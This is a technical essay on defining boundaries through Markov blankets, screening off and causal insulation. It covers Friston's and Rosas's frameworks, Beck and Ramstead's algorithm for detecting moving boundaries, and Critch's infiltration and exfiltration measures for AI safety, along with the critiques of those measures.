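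*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) gives the continuous-time version and notes that this version does not refer to a steady state. It still conditions on the initial states, which matters for memory. If the shout through the window falls within the recording, the boundary's history includes it and accounts for the bit that V and E share. If the recording starts after the window has closed, that bit is part of the initial states, and the observer can explain it only by knowing those states.

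The heating panel passes the new test. The bedroom air and the street air had a correlation of 0.2 given only the panel's present temperature. The correlation disappears given the panel's whole temperature record and the initial states, because each body of air then departs from its expected course only because of its own noise.

In practice, researchers derive this independence from assumed equations and seldom test it on data. Two binary boundary variables have about 1.1 trillion possible joint histories over 20 steps, so no realistic experiment would produce the same history twice.

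### Boundaries that both sides push

The derivation needs every boundary variable to respond directly to one side only. Imagine a flexible wall whose movement at each step is the push from inside plus the push from outside plus some noise:

Bₜ₊₁ = Eₜ + Vₜ + noise

If the two pushes and the noise are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, then given the wall's movement, the pushes have a correlation of −1/2 and share about 0.21 bits of information at every step. If the wall moved less than the outside push would suggest, the inside was probably pushing back. The wall's movement is a collider, a common effect of both pushes, and a longer record adds more colliders rather than removing the dependence. Yet if the wall is clamped, neither push reaches the other side.

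Some of the literature on histories does not exclude the flexible wall. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, first write equations in which the boundary's motion may depend on inside and outside together, and state that this form "guarantees a Markov blanket" if the noises are independent. The flexible wall fits this description but has no such blanket. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, start from the same equations and reason that an observed boundary path acts as a known driving force on two independent subsystems. This would be right if an experimenter had imposed the path, but a path that the two subsystems produced is also evidence about what both of them did.

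Sandved-Smith and Da Costa then remove the problem by splitting the blanket into sensory and active parts. If the outside pushes only an outer plate S, the inside pushes only an inner plate A, and the plates' noises are independent, then each plate's movement is evidence about only one side. The plates can still push each other at the next step. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) include the split from the start and state the two conditions their derivation needs: no variable's motion depends on both the inside and the outside, and the noises are independent.

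Whether a boundary has two such parts depends on its physics, not on how we label it. A thick wall may have them, but a thin membrane that moves as one piece does not, and neither does the chemical flow across the edge of Pearson's simulated spots.

The condition on noise excludes confounders. Suppose the timer in the earlier bedroom example takes a new random setting at every step. The lamp and the blindfolded sleeper each follow the timer, and the pane follows the lamp. Given the pane's whole history, the lamp and sleeper still share about 0.12 bits per step, because the timer is a source of noise common to both. Shared noise within the boundary also interferes with screening off. If a gust shakes both plates of the wall equally, the difference between their movements reveals the difference between the two pushes.

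### Independence without insulation

Sparse coupling, a divided boundary and independent noises together imply independence over histories, but the converse is false. Suppose the street lamp burns every night and wakes the sleeper every night through a hole in the wall. Neither record varies, so the two are independent given any history of the pane, even though switching off the lamp would let the person sleep.

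Systems that do vary can pass in the same way. Without noise, the initial states determine everything that follows, so the histories are independent given those states, no matter how strongly the inside and outside interact. The heater with a perfect outdoor thermometer also passes, because the outdoor temperature can be read from the heater's own record.

The evidence of a leak, averaged per step, can shrink as records get longer. Suppose the outdoor temperature varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 5 degrees but stays constant during each one. At every step, a sensor in the wall, which serves as the boundary, reads the outdoor temperature with an error of about 1 degree. Air from a crack also brings the room to that temperature at every step, again with an error of about 1 degree. Given the sensor's readings, the room's record and the outdoor temperature share 0.49 bits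 after one step and 0.50 bits after 100 steps, or 0.005 bits per step. The total hardly grows because more sensor readings leave less uncertainty about the outdoor temperature. If an experimenter set the outdoor temperature with the same spread, it would convey 2.35 bits to the room in a single step.

If a system is insulated and the other conditions hold, its boundary's history therefore screens off the inside, even though a snapshot of the boundary may not. But we still cannot conclude from the histories alone that the boundary insulates.

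### When a snapshot is enough

In *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, Hesp (2022) argued that blankets close when interactions are local and the interacting subsystems are separable in time. Local interaction rules out influences that bypass the boundary. Separation in time can make Pearl's kind of blanket, applied to a single moment, agree with a causal blanket built from the past.

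In the original heating panel example, the panel's temperature fluctuated roughly as fast as the air responded to it. If the panel's temperature fluctuates 100 times more slowly over the same range, the correlation between the two bodies of air, given the panel's present temperature, falls from 0.2 to about 0.01. The panel's temperature a few minutes ago was almost the same as it is now, so its past temperatures add little information.

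A panel that wanders 100 times faster gives the same 0.01, because the air averages out the fluctuations before they leave a trace. Memory doesn't average this way. The person remembered a one-second shout through the window for an hour, and the snapshot failed as badly as it could despite the wide separation of time scales. So for organisms with memories, different speeds are not enough, and the boundary itself has to retain whatever the two sides still have in common.

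### Closed levels

A similar question arises about levels of description. A program that computes c = a + b gives the same result whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing, and in this sense the software is shielded from the hardware. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a macroscopic level, such as the program, can be self-contained: informational, causal and computational closure.

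A level is informationally closed if knowing the microscopic past does not improve predictions of the macroscopic future:

I(macro past; macro future) = I(micro past; macro future)

A macroscopic level is causally closed if two ways of grouping histories match one to one. The first groups macroscopic histories that lead to the same forecast of the macroscopic future, and the second groups microscopic histories by the same rule. When the groups match, every difference that matters to the macroscopic future is visible at the macroscopic level. Rosas and colleagues infer that every intervention that matters can also be made at that level.

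Computational closure groups the histories at each level, microscopic and macroscopic, by the forecasts they give of that level's own future. It requires only that merging microscopic groups produces the macroscopic ones. If each macroscopic state summarizes the present microscopic state, informational closure implies computational closure, but not the reverse.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, but both definitions use only observed probabilities, so the proof does not by itself show that prediction and intervention agree. As they state, a causal interpretation also requires the assumption that the system is fully observed, meaning that interventions leave its conditional probabilities unchanged. *Emergence* (2025), a review, informally explains causal closure as the ability to control a system at the macroscopic scale without lower-level information,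 and reports the equivalence without this assumption.

The proviso matters for events that never happen. Suppose a counter advances by one at each step unless a hardware fault flag is set, and the flag has never been set. The counter's past predicts its future perfectly, so informational and causal closure both hold. But an engineer who sets the flag will stop the counter, and nobody could have learned this from a record of its normal operation, however detailed.

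Rosas and colleagues note that pure noise is informationally closed "while having no real causal structure", and that a quantity that never changes is also closed. They propose excluding such cases by examining what each level computes, since noise and constants both reduce to a machine with a single state. The counter passes this stricter test because it steps through a sequence of different states.

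### Finding moving boundaries in data

Most of this work takes the choice of boundary variables as given. In a flame or a living cell, the matter at the edge is constantly replaced, so the boundary has to move from one set of particles to another. Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm to find such boundaries in recordings.

The algorithm labels every observed element at every moment as inside, boundary or environment. An element cannot pass directly from inside to environment. Each label has its own few summary variables, which drive the elements with that label, and the summaries of inside and environment do not influence each other directly. The algorithm alternates between updating the labels and updating the summaries until both stop changing. A system can have an enormous number of possible blankets, so Beck and Ramstead add a preference for simple overall dynamics. They ran the algorithm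 on each problem at least ten times and kept the run with the best score for fit and simplicity.

They tested it on four simulations. The first was a Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass momentum along the row. An earlier method for finding a fixed blanket identified one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment, and balls became boundary only briefly, when they collided. Its second most common result labelled the resting balls as the boundary, with a moving ball on either side. Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the cradle both ways.

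In a simulation of a burning fuse, the algorithm tracked the flame as an object with a boundary at its front and back, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. The flame's position appeared mainly in the summary of the environment, while the summary of the inside tracked the release of heat. Some runs instead identified the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower.

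The third test used a single point moving on a Lorenz attractor. The point circles in one of two regions and occasionally crosses to the other. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" on the way between them. The object and environment never exist at the same time, so the boundary separates two phases of the point's behaviour, and there is no outside that could act on an inside.

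The last test used a swarm of particles that gathers into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm eleven objects, and it used five: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. Several of these are stages in the development of the same part.

The labels agree well with what a person would pick out, which was one of the aims. They are weaker evidence about influence, because the model sets the direct influence between inside and environment to zero before it is fitted to data and so cannot detect any. It also assumes that all dynamics are linear and treats any departure from linearity as noise. For this reason, and because the labels drift towards uniform guesses when data stop arriving, Beck and Ramstead say that the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction". They claim no metaphysical significance for the objects it finds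 and value the labels as a way to compress and predict.

None of the four tests intervened to check a boundary that the algorithm had found. Beck and Ramstead varied how many balls they released and from what angle, and they varied the fuse's fuel, oxygen and ignition temperature, but only to produce more recordings to label. In a simulation, one could check a boundary by clamping its elements, disturbing the environment and seeing whether the inside responds. For the algorithm's second labelling of the cradle, this would mean fixing the resting balls in place and releasing the ball at one end. For its preferred labelling, the check would be impossible for most of each swing, because between collisions no ball belongs to the boundary.

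## Critch's boundaries for AI safety and the replies, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed that AI systems should respect boundaries. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), his post on the online forum LessWrong, defines a boundary and gives two measures, in bits, of how much it leaks. He describes the boundary as a causal separation but calculates both measures from an observational distribution.

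### Why Critch wanted a definition

Critch listed eight problems in AI safety that a better account of boundaries might help to solve. They include confining an AI system to a few permitted channels, building one that accepts correction, and keeping one from causing needless side effects. One approach to such problems is to teach the system what people want, but wants are hard to observe, and a membrane is easier to identify. In *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (2023), Chris Lakin, who organised workshops on the idea, suggests that respecting a bacterium's boundary would probably mean not disrupting its membrane, without first needing to know its preferences.

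Critch also related boundaries to bargaining. Theories of negotiation often assume that each party has a fallback, such as going home, with a fixed value if the talks fail. That value is fixed only if the other party can't change it by interfering with the home, so the fallback depends on a boundary.

Critch speculates that respect for boundaries tends to become a shared norm, because parties with different values can still agree on concepts such as "Shannon's mutual information and Pearl's causation". Critch's definition of a boundary draws on both mutual information, which is used to define screening off, and Pearl's causation, which is used to define insulation.

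### The world in four parts

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. The state W includes every detail of the world. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state given the present state. T and a distribution over starting states together determine φ, a distribution over entire histories of the world.

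Each state of the world divides into four parts:

- the viscera V, which are the inside of the organism;
- the active boundary A, made up of the boundary features that the viscera mainly control, such as a bacterium's flagella;
- the passive boundary S, made up of those that the environment mainly controls, such as its receptors (Critch writes P, for perception);
- the environment E, which is everything else.

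The four parts together determine W, and no detail belongs to two of them. They need not be regions of space.

Arrows in the causal diagram run from each time step to the next, and four possible arrows are missing. The environment does not act directly on the viscera or the active boundary, and the viscera do not act directly on the environment or the passive boundary. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, illustrates the permitted route with a light shone into someone's eyes. The light acts on the eyes, which act on the brain.

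These are the same four influences that Friston's sparse coupling excludes. After drafting the definition, Critch found a nearly identical diagram in a 2022 book that Friston co-wrote. Unlike Friston, Critch doubts that organisms minimize surprise and thinks it more likely that they persist because they tend to preserve themselves as decision-makers.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how far the missing arrows are from being truly absent. Infiltration is

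Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ)

Somebody who already knows the present viscera and boundary predicts the organism's next viscera and next action. Infiltration is the number of bits by which knowing the environment as well would improve the prediction. Exfiltration is the mirror image:

Aggₜ I(Sₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Sₜ, Eₜ)

Exfiltration is the number of bits that the viscera add to a prediction of the next environment and the next passive boundary. Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number. Critch doesn't specify whether Agg is an average, an average that discounts the future, or a maximum. If the environment conveys one bit to the inside at one step in 1,000 and nothing at the others, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit.

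Because these measures concern transitions, they avoid two problems with snapshot blankets. The person who remembers a shout through a window that has since closed still shares a bit with the coin on the pavement. But the coin doesn't help predict the person's next state once their present state is known, so infiltration is zero. The heating panel that warms both the bedroom and the street also causes no infiltration if it forms the boundary, even though its present temperature doesn't screen off the bedroom from the street.

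Infiltration also measures how far the organism is from following a decision rule, which Critch defines as a function that takes the present V, A and S and gives probabilities for the next V and A. Such a rule ignores the environment, so it describes the organism imperfectly if the environment acts directly on the inside. Infiltration at a step is the smallest error any such rule can achieve, where the error is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's, with each state weighted by how often it occurs.

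Low infiltration alone does not identify an organism. In a cellular automaton, each cell responds only to itself and its neighbours. If S is the outermost layer of cells in any patch of the grid, A is the next layer and V is the rest, no influence can cross both S and A in one step. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore both zero, even if the patch is empty. Critch therefore also requires the boundary and viscera to carry out a decision process that keeps the whole arrangement going. An organism meets this requirement over some period if one decision rule describes it well throughout. A bacterium that swam into acid would soon fail to meet it, because the bacterium would die and no steering rule would describe what was left.

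### When the measure is causal

Critch requires the boundary to separate the viscera from the environment causally, at least approximately. He says that if both measures are zero, there is "a perfect information boundary", with perception and action as separate directions of causal influence. But both measures are conditional mutual informations under φ, an observational distribution, and neither includes an intervention. Three added assumptions would allow a causal conclusion to be drawn from them.

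If W really is the full state of the world, there can be no hidden confounder, because every common cause belongs to one of the four parts. In Critch's scheme, the timer that controls both the street lamp and the alarm clock is part of the environment, and it acts on the sleeper without going through the pane. If the timer takes a fresh random setting at every step and the sleeper copies it with probability 0.9, infiltration is about 0.53 bits per step, and an experimenter who set the timer by hand would confirm the leak. The dependence between lamp and sleeper was misleading only because the observer had left out the timer.

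The measure also requires every relevant situation to have positive probability, because φ provides no information about what the inside would do in situations that never arise.

The remaining assumption is that the random disturbances affecting the inside and the outside during a step are independent. This fails when the lamp changes at random and wakes the sleeper between two readings. Rosas and colleagues count such fast influences in the remainder left by their causal blankets, but Critch's two measures omit them, so infiltration can be zero even when the lamp wakes the sleeper.

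Under all three assumptions, infiltration is zero if and only if the environment cannot change the next viscera and action while an experimenter holds the present V, A and S fixed. This is causal insulation over one step, with the active boundary included in what needs protection.

Critch's construction contains both definitions of a boundary, screening off in φ and causal insulation in the transition function T. T covers every state, including states that never occur. A decision rule describes the organism perfectly, in Critch's sense, only if it matches T in every state, which is a condition on the mechanism. A perfect rule therefore implies zero infiltration. Critch also asserts the converse, but it needs the assumption about positive probability.

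### A rare intrusion

The difference between φ and T can be as large as the measure allows. Suppose that the inside is a single bit, that the boundary has only one state, and that an intruder outside flips the inside whenever E = 1. When E = 0, the inside stays as it is. Anyone who knows the present V and E can predict the next V with certainty, so infiltration is simply the uncertainty about E:

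−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability that E = 1.

Infiltration is 1 bit per step if the intruder strikes half the time, 0.011 bits if it strikes once in a thousand steps, and zero if it never strikes. An experimenter who sets E to 1 flips the inside in all three cases.

Using the maximum over time instead of the average doesn't help. An intruder who strikes with probability 0.001 at every step contributes 0.011 bits at each one, so the maximum is also 0.011 bits. If E is always 1, the inside flips at every step, but infiltration is zero because a certain event conveys no information.

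Channel capacity, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the most information a sender could convey to a receiver by choosing how often to use each input. In this example, the environment is the sender and the next state of the inside is the receiver. The capacity stays at 1 bit per step, which an intruder would reach by striking half the time.

| How often E = 1 | Infiltration (bits) | Effect of do(E=1) | Capacity (bits) |
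|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all steps | 1 | Flips the inside | 1 |
| One step in 1,000 | 0.011 | Flips the inside | 1 |
| Never | 0 | Flips the inside | 1 |
| Always | 0 | Flips the inside | 1 |

Capacity depends only on T. For any given state of the viscera and boundary, it is zero exactly when every setting of the environment leads to the same probabilities for what happens next inside, so it tests causal insulation directly. However, it requires knowledge of T. The capacity can't be estimated from a record in which the intruder never strikes, so somebody must either know how the lock works or try to break in.

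Exfiltration has the same weakness in the other direction. If a neighbour runs a perfect simulation of the sleeper's mind in step with the original, the environment, which includes the neighbour's computer, already determines V. V then adds nothing to any prediction, so exfiltration is zero even if the sleeper's thoughts are also leaking through the wall, which is what the measure is meant to detect. Lakin and the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, discuss such a case in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), where Lakin remarks that people would no longer be sovereign from the standpoint of someone able to simulate them from a detailed brain scan.

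### Agents that move

In November 2023, the researcher Abram Demski published Sam Eisenstat's argument that no Markov blanket can enclose an agent that moves in response to what it meets.

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* (2023), a summary by Lakin, illustrates the argument with a grasshopper. Each variable in the model describes the contents of one small region of space at one time. The grasshopper may hop left or right, depending on what it senses, and the model allows for both. A blanket is a set of variables that must be chosen for the model as a whole. If it encloses both landing places, it also encloses empty air, because the grasshopper will land in only one. If it encloses only the regions that are certain to contain the grasshopper, it no longer encloses the grasshopper after the jump.

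Eisenstat's argument rules out the reply that the blanket moves with the grasshopper and we just don't know yet where that is. Conditional independence is a property of the whole distribution over all possible outcomes, so learning which way the grasshopper jumped does not change which sets of variables are blankets. The problem does not arise for an agent that sits still or follows a fixed course. It also does not arise in a model with one variable for the grasshopper's state at each moment, wherever it is, but anyone who builds that model must already have located the grasshopper without using a blanket.

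Lakin reports that three other alignment researchers disagreed with the criticism. The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted it only for Markov blankets made of fixed nodes in a graph. In a comment on Lakin's post, he pointed out that the general definition requires only statistical independence, so the boundary can consist of variables computed from the state of the world, such as the temperature at the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Wentworth had no full account of how to define such moving variables, but wrote that "Markov blankets still seem like the right building block".

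Critch's definition allows this because V, A, S and E are functions of the world state and don't have to be places. Demski accepted that the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption and withdrew the general form of the claim.

Demski then raised a difficulty that bears more directly on the two definitions. A set of nodes in a causal graph comes with arrows, so we know what acts on it and what it acts on. A variable computed from the whole state has no arrows of its own, so it may satisfy the required independences without having a defined "input" and "output", which Critch's active and passive boundaries need.

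Moving from fixed nodes to computed variables keeps screening off but may lose causal insulation. For example, an experimenter could set the grasshopper's skin temperature to 30 degrees by warming the air around it or by carrying it to a warmer spot. Carrying it also changes what it can see and eat, so the two manipulations have different effects, and do(skin temperature = 30) has no single meaning. Conditioning on a skin temperature of 30 degrees is still well defined. To repair this, another participant in the discussion proposed building a second, coarser causal model and requiring every intervention in it to correspond to interventions on the detailed one. For the grasshopper, the coarse model would have to specify how the temperature is changed.

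Even the computed variables can be hard to find. *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, by Biehl, considers the glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which cells switch on and off according to how many neighbours are on. Biehl tries to use Critch's four parts to split the automaton into two interacting machines, one for the glider and one for its environment, and finds that no function from the state of the grid to the state of the glider makes this possible.

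The obstacle arises when a grid contains two gliders and the front one already has the exact position and form that the rear one will have in seventeen steps. The grid alone doesn't show whether the glider being followed is the rear one at the start of its journey or the front one seventeen steps into it. Wentworth's computed variables must therefore sometimes depend on history as well as the present state. The split should also appear and disappear with the glider, and a fixed function cannot make this happen. Biehl sees promise in mathematical tools that let the connections between systems change over time, but thinks they are not yet sufficient for systems that appear, grow or replicate. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, which relabels every element at every moment, is a later and more practical answer to the problem of movement.

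### Direction and time

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant welcomed Critch's definition in a comment on the original post, chiefly because its arrows have a direction. He had been thinking of boundaries in terms of screening off, which is the same in both directions, and wrote that the post showed how important a mistake this was. Infiltration and exfiltration can differ. For example, if the person in the bedroom has a radio transmitter but no receiver, only exfiltration is positive.

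Garrabrant was less happy with the division of the boundary into A and S, because some features of a boundary seem to belong to both or to neither. One example is the flexible wall that the inside and outside both push. If we call the wall active, the outside acts on it directly and causes infiltration of half a bit per step; if we call it passive, the inside acts on it directly and causes exfiltration at the same rate.

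Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more, measuring control by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit for a joint result among the contributors. This gives a tie for the flexible wall, where the two pushes are equally strong. Garrabrant suggested letting the parts overlap, so that the active part contains everything through which information flows out of the viscera, and the passive part contains everything through which information flows out of the environment. The flexible wall would then be in both parts.

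*Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant 2022) describes a boundary as an overlap between the inside and the outside. If we describe a house and the street outside by their temperatures, the state of the inside is the pattern of temperatures in the house, including the surface of the walls, and the state of the outside is the pattern in the street, including that same surface. The two patterns must agree on the surface, but otherwise any pattern in the house can occur with any pattern in the street. The walls thus screen off the inside from the outside in a sense that concerns what is possible and does not involve probabilities.

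This version of screening off treats the rare intruder better because it considers only which combinations are possible, not how probable they are. If the inside is now 0, it can be 1 at the next step only if E = 1, and it can remain 0 only if E = 0. Some combinations of E and the next inside state are therefore impossible, so the boundary fails whether the intruder strikes half the time or once in a thousand steps. But if the intruder never strikes, the only possible combination is E = 0 with an unchanged inside, so the boundary still passes.

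*Boundaries vs Frames* acknowledges a gap in Garrabrant's framework, which cannot express the direction in which information flows. Garrabrant objected to Critch's time steps, arguing that time and boundaries are both mostly a matter of screening off, so a theory of boundaries should not take time for granted. Lakin's call for workshop participants lists this dependence on physical time among the open questions. In the conversation with Lakin, davidad calls a single discrete clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate" and says he would prefer to record only which events can influence which, without ordering events that cannot influence each other.

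Even in the bedroom example, infiltration depends on how often the observer takes readings, though the window stays the same. Suppose a coin toss sets the lamp afresh at each step, the pane matches the lamp's previous state with probability 0.9, and the sleeper matches the pane's previous state with probability 0.9. All influence goes through the pane, so infiltration is zero when the observer takes a reading at every step. If the observer reads only every second step, the lamp's light has time to reach the pane and then the sleeper between readings. The lamp's last recorded state then helps predict the sleeper's next state, while the pane's does not, and infiltration rises to 0.32 bits per reading. If the observer reads every third step, infiltration falls back to zero, because the sleeper's next state then depends on a lamp setting that occurred between readings and was not recorded.

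### Which histories should count?

In 2024 a researcher writing as Dalcy argued that Critch's definition is incomplete because it depends on which histories of the world φ makes likely. Dalcy's test case was Lenia, an artificial life system that is a cellular automaton with continuous space, time and states. In *Lenia*, Chan (2018) identified more than 400 "species" of lifelike patterns, many of them resilient. According to Dalcy, a resilient pattern gliding across the grid seems to have a boundary because we imagine it meeting various hazards, such as a bullet, and surviving most of them.

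To calculate infiltration, one must first decide how probable such encounters are. One simple choice of φ contains only the pattern, starting at a random place and gliding in a random direction. Because the rest of that world is empty, many divisions unrelated to the pattern will also have low infiltration and exfiltration. A richer φ, with bullets and other patterns to run into, would rule out these accidental boundaries, but someone has to choose which ones to include.

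The dependence can be calculated exactly for a ring of 100 cells. At each step every cell copies its left neighbour, so the whole pattern moves one place to the right. Let the inside be 50 neighbouring cells and the outside the other 50, with no boundary between them. If exactly one cell is lit and we know where it starts, every later state is certain and infiltration is zero. The same is true for any other division of the ring, and for any deterministic world with a known starting state. If the lit cell starts at a random place, infiltration is 0.07 bits per step, because the light seldom crosses into the inside. If every cell starts lit or dark at random, it is 1 bit per step. The rule is the same in all three cases, and so is the effect an experimenter could have on the inside by switching the cell next to it.

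Dalcy proposed that φ should come from the stable mechanisms of the world. If the world contains a gun that fires in random directions, or if food is scarce, φ should give weight to histories with bullets and hunger, but not to a history whose starting state someone has arranged so precisely that everything later becomes noise. No mechanism in the world would produce that history. But anyone who knows the mechanisms well enough to choose φ already has a causal model. Dalcy concluded that one should start from that model and test boundaries by intervening, in the style of the 2022 method Discovering Agents. This would also be more efficient, because one can use the model to choose which interventions to try, whereas φ has to include enough examples of each intervention.

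Dalcy conceded that Critch's definition is already causal in a trivial sense. Since W includes everything, a sufficiently rich φ contains every disturbance that nature produces, and each one serves as an intervention. This follows from the assumptions above, because when the observer records the whole state and every relevant situation occurs, observing a state and setting it give the same probabilities for the next step. The remaining dispute is over whether φ is ever rich enough. It may be for wind and weather, but an intruder who has not yet struck is a harder case, because the record doesn't include the dangerous event.

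A causal model still requires a choice about which interventions to count. Taken literally, causal insulation covers every pair of outside values, and some outside value will affect the inside of any boundary. No cell membrane would survive if an experimenter heated the surrounding fluid to the temperature of the sun. To avoid failing every boundary, one has to limit the interventions to those that someone or something might plausibly carry out, which is close to Dalcy's test for histories. This limit is still easier to defend than a set of weights, just as someone testing a lock must decide which tools a burglar might bring but need not estimate how often burglars come.

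When a reader asked whether mutual information and causation could be linked, Dalcy guessed that boundaries would need separate measures for informational and causal separation. The neighbour with the perfect simulation has all the information in the sleeper's mind but may have no way to disturb it. Causal access can also exist without shared information, as with the intruder who never strikes but could change the inside at any time.

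## Defining a boundary by intervention, 2022 to 2026

Dalcy's proposal to test boundaries by intervening can reveal weaknesses that no intruder has yet exploited, because somebody deliberately tests for them. But unlike a record of past events, an experiment requires somebody to decide which interventions to allow and somebody outside the system to carry them out. The experimenter must also be able to set the outside and the boundary separately, which can be impossible regardless of skill. For example, if E is the number of lit lamps in a street and B records whether any lamp is lit, nobody can set E to three while holding B at "none".

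### Regime variables

The statistician Philip Dawid includes the allowed interventions in the model. Every quantity that somebody may set has a regime variable, which specifies how that quantity gets its value. The street lamp's regime variable, F_E, can be either idle, which leaves the lamp to its usual causes, or one of the interventions do(E=0) and do(E=1). F_E has no probability distribution because it represents a choice that somebody makes from outside. The model is therefore a family of distributions, one for each combination of choices.

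Independence still makes sense for such a variable. V is independent of F_E if V has the same distribution whichever value F_E takes. In the barometer example, the probability of a storm given a low needle is 0.65 when the needle's regime is idle and 0.26 when somebody has pushed the needle down, so the storm depends on the regime given the reading alone. Given both the reading and the pressure, the storm no longer depends on the regime. On low-pressure days, its probability is 0.9 in either case. Soares and colleagues use a condition of this form to express that no hidden factor distorts a comparison of treated and untreated patients. The outcome must be independent of the treatment's regime, given the treatment and the recorded facts about the patient.

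With ⊥ for "is independent of", the two definitions of a boundary now look alike:

Screening off: V ⊥ E given B, with every regime idle

Causal insulation: V ⊥ F_E given F_B = do(b), for every b

If F_E ranges only over the settings do(e), the second line is the definition of insulation used so far. If F_E may also be idle, the second line becomes Niemiro's stricter test, which also requires that leaving the outside alone give the same result as setting it. The two trains fail this test.

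All data from an undisturbed system come from the idle regime. Soares and colleagues call causal discovery from observational data an extrapolation because it uses data from this one value of the regime variable to draw conclusions about all its values. Faithfulness is one rule for extrapolating, but it can lead to badly wrong conclusions, as in the heater example.

If a quantity has no regime variable, nobody can set it in that model, and Soares and colleagues think most quantities in real data are like this. In their models, only the treatment has a regime variable. Testing whether the outside can affect the inside requires regime variables for E and B but not for V, which is useful when the inside is a person's mind. Leaks from the inside to the outside, which Critch's exfiltration is meant to measure, are harder to test because the experimenter would have to set the inside.

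### Causal spaces

Dawid's models still usually come with a graph. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, work in a framework from 2023 that needs neither a graph nor equations. A causal space has an observational distribution and a set of possible outcomes made up of separate components. For each group of components and each way of fixing their values, it also has a causal kernel, the distribution that results from forcing those values. The two axioms are that forcing nothing gives back the observational distribution, and that a forced component has its forced value with certainty.

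These axioms leave the remaining kernels free. Two causal spaces can therefore match on every observation but differ on whether a boundary insulates, as the two bedrooms with the same records did. Combining the components in every possible way also assumes that they can be set separately, so a count of lamps and a record of whether any are lit are unsuitable components to use together.

Park and Zhou's running example is travel insurance. In the observational distribution, 0.625% of travellers pay 1,000 francs for an accident. Forcing every traveller to buy insurance lowers this to zero, and forbidding insurance raises it to 1.5%. Among travellers who choose to go without insurance, the figure is about 1.3%. Park and Zhou define effects on particular events, such as paying 1,000 francs, as well as on whole variables. For a boundary, one can then ask whether the outside can change the probability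 that a cell dies, while ignoring changes in the third decimal place of the cell's temperature.

*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) uses a distinction between active and dormant effects that matters for anyone who tests a wall. E has an active effect on V if setting E alone changes the probabilities of V. It has no effect if setting E makes no difference to those probabilities, whatever else the experimenter sets. The effect is dormant if setting E alone makes no difference, but setting E does make a difference when the experimenter also sets something else.

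The outside bit that reached the inside by two wires has a dormant effect, which appears only when someone holds one wire fixed. In the chain, the lamp has an active effect on the sleeper even though the pane insulates perfectly. The outside has no effect at all only if it meets the conditions for both total isolation and insulation. An experimenter who changes one component at a time, without holding others fixed, will miss every dormant effect. With ten other components, there are 1,024 possible sets of components to hold fixed.

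### Stable blankets

The list of interventions also determines which variables are worth knowing. Pearl's Markov blanket contains the variables that help predict V while the system is undisturbed, but some of those predictions fail when someone intervenes. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019), Pfister and colleagues proposed replacing it with a stable blanket, the set of variables that best predicts V among the sets whose predictions still hold under a given list of interventions.

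In the door chime example, the Markov blanket of the person's button consists of the chime and the visitor's button. If the chime sounds and the visitor has not pressed, the person inside certainly has. This prediction remains correct if the only intervention allowed is paying visitors to press more often, so the stable blanket is the same as the Markov blanket. Now consider a second intervention, connecting the chime to a battery. If the chime then sounds and the visitor has not pressed, the probability that the person pressed is still 1/2. The stable blanket therefore can't include the chime, and without the chime the visitor's button doesn't help predict the person's, so the stable blanket is empty.

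In a graph that includes all common causes, V's stable blanket ranges from Pearl's Markov blanket to V's parents, the set that insulation requires. It is the Markov blanket when nobody intervenes on anything V acts on, and it shrinks to the parents when interventions reach all of V's children. The disagreement between the two definitions is therefore partly a matter of degree, depending on how much of V's surroundings someone might intervene on.

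Pfister and colleagues look for these sets in data from several environments by ranking variables twice, once by how much they contribute to predictions that stay the same across environments and once by how well they predict in at least one. A variable that does well only in the second ranking probably belongs to the Markov blanket and not to the stable blanket. But the environments in the data have to differ in the ways that matter, because a chime that nobody has ever connected to a battery will look stable.

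### Who stands outside?

Soares and colleagues require, informally, that nothing in the system influence the agent who chooses the regime. A nurse who tosses a coin to decide whether to switch on the lamp meets this requirement, but one who switches it on when the sleeper stirs does not, because the sleeper then partly controls the experiment.

Some psychologists have objected that "outside" is a relative term, because one agent's intervention is an ordinary cause from another agent's point of view. For example, the nurse decides to switch on the lamp, but for the sleeper the light is another event in the street. On this view, where a modeller draws the boundary depends on what the model is for, and intervention cannot show where a physical boundary is. The problem is especially serious for Critch's model, because its environment contains everything except the organism and leaves no room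 for an outside experimenter.

The objection is right about the choice of variables and regimes, but that choice does not make the result of a test arbitrary. Two modellers who agree on V, B, E and a list of interventions can still be wrong about whether the sleeper wakes, and the experiment will show that they are. Insulation also keeps its meaning in a world with nobody outside, because Critch's transition function gives the next state for every present state, including those that nobody can bring about.

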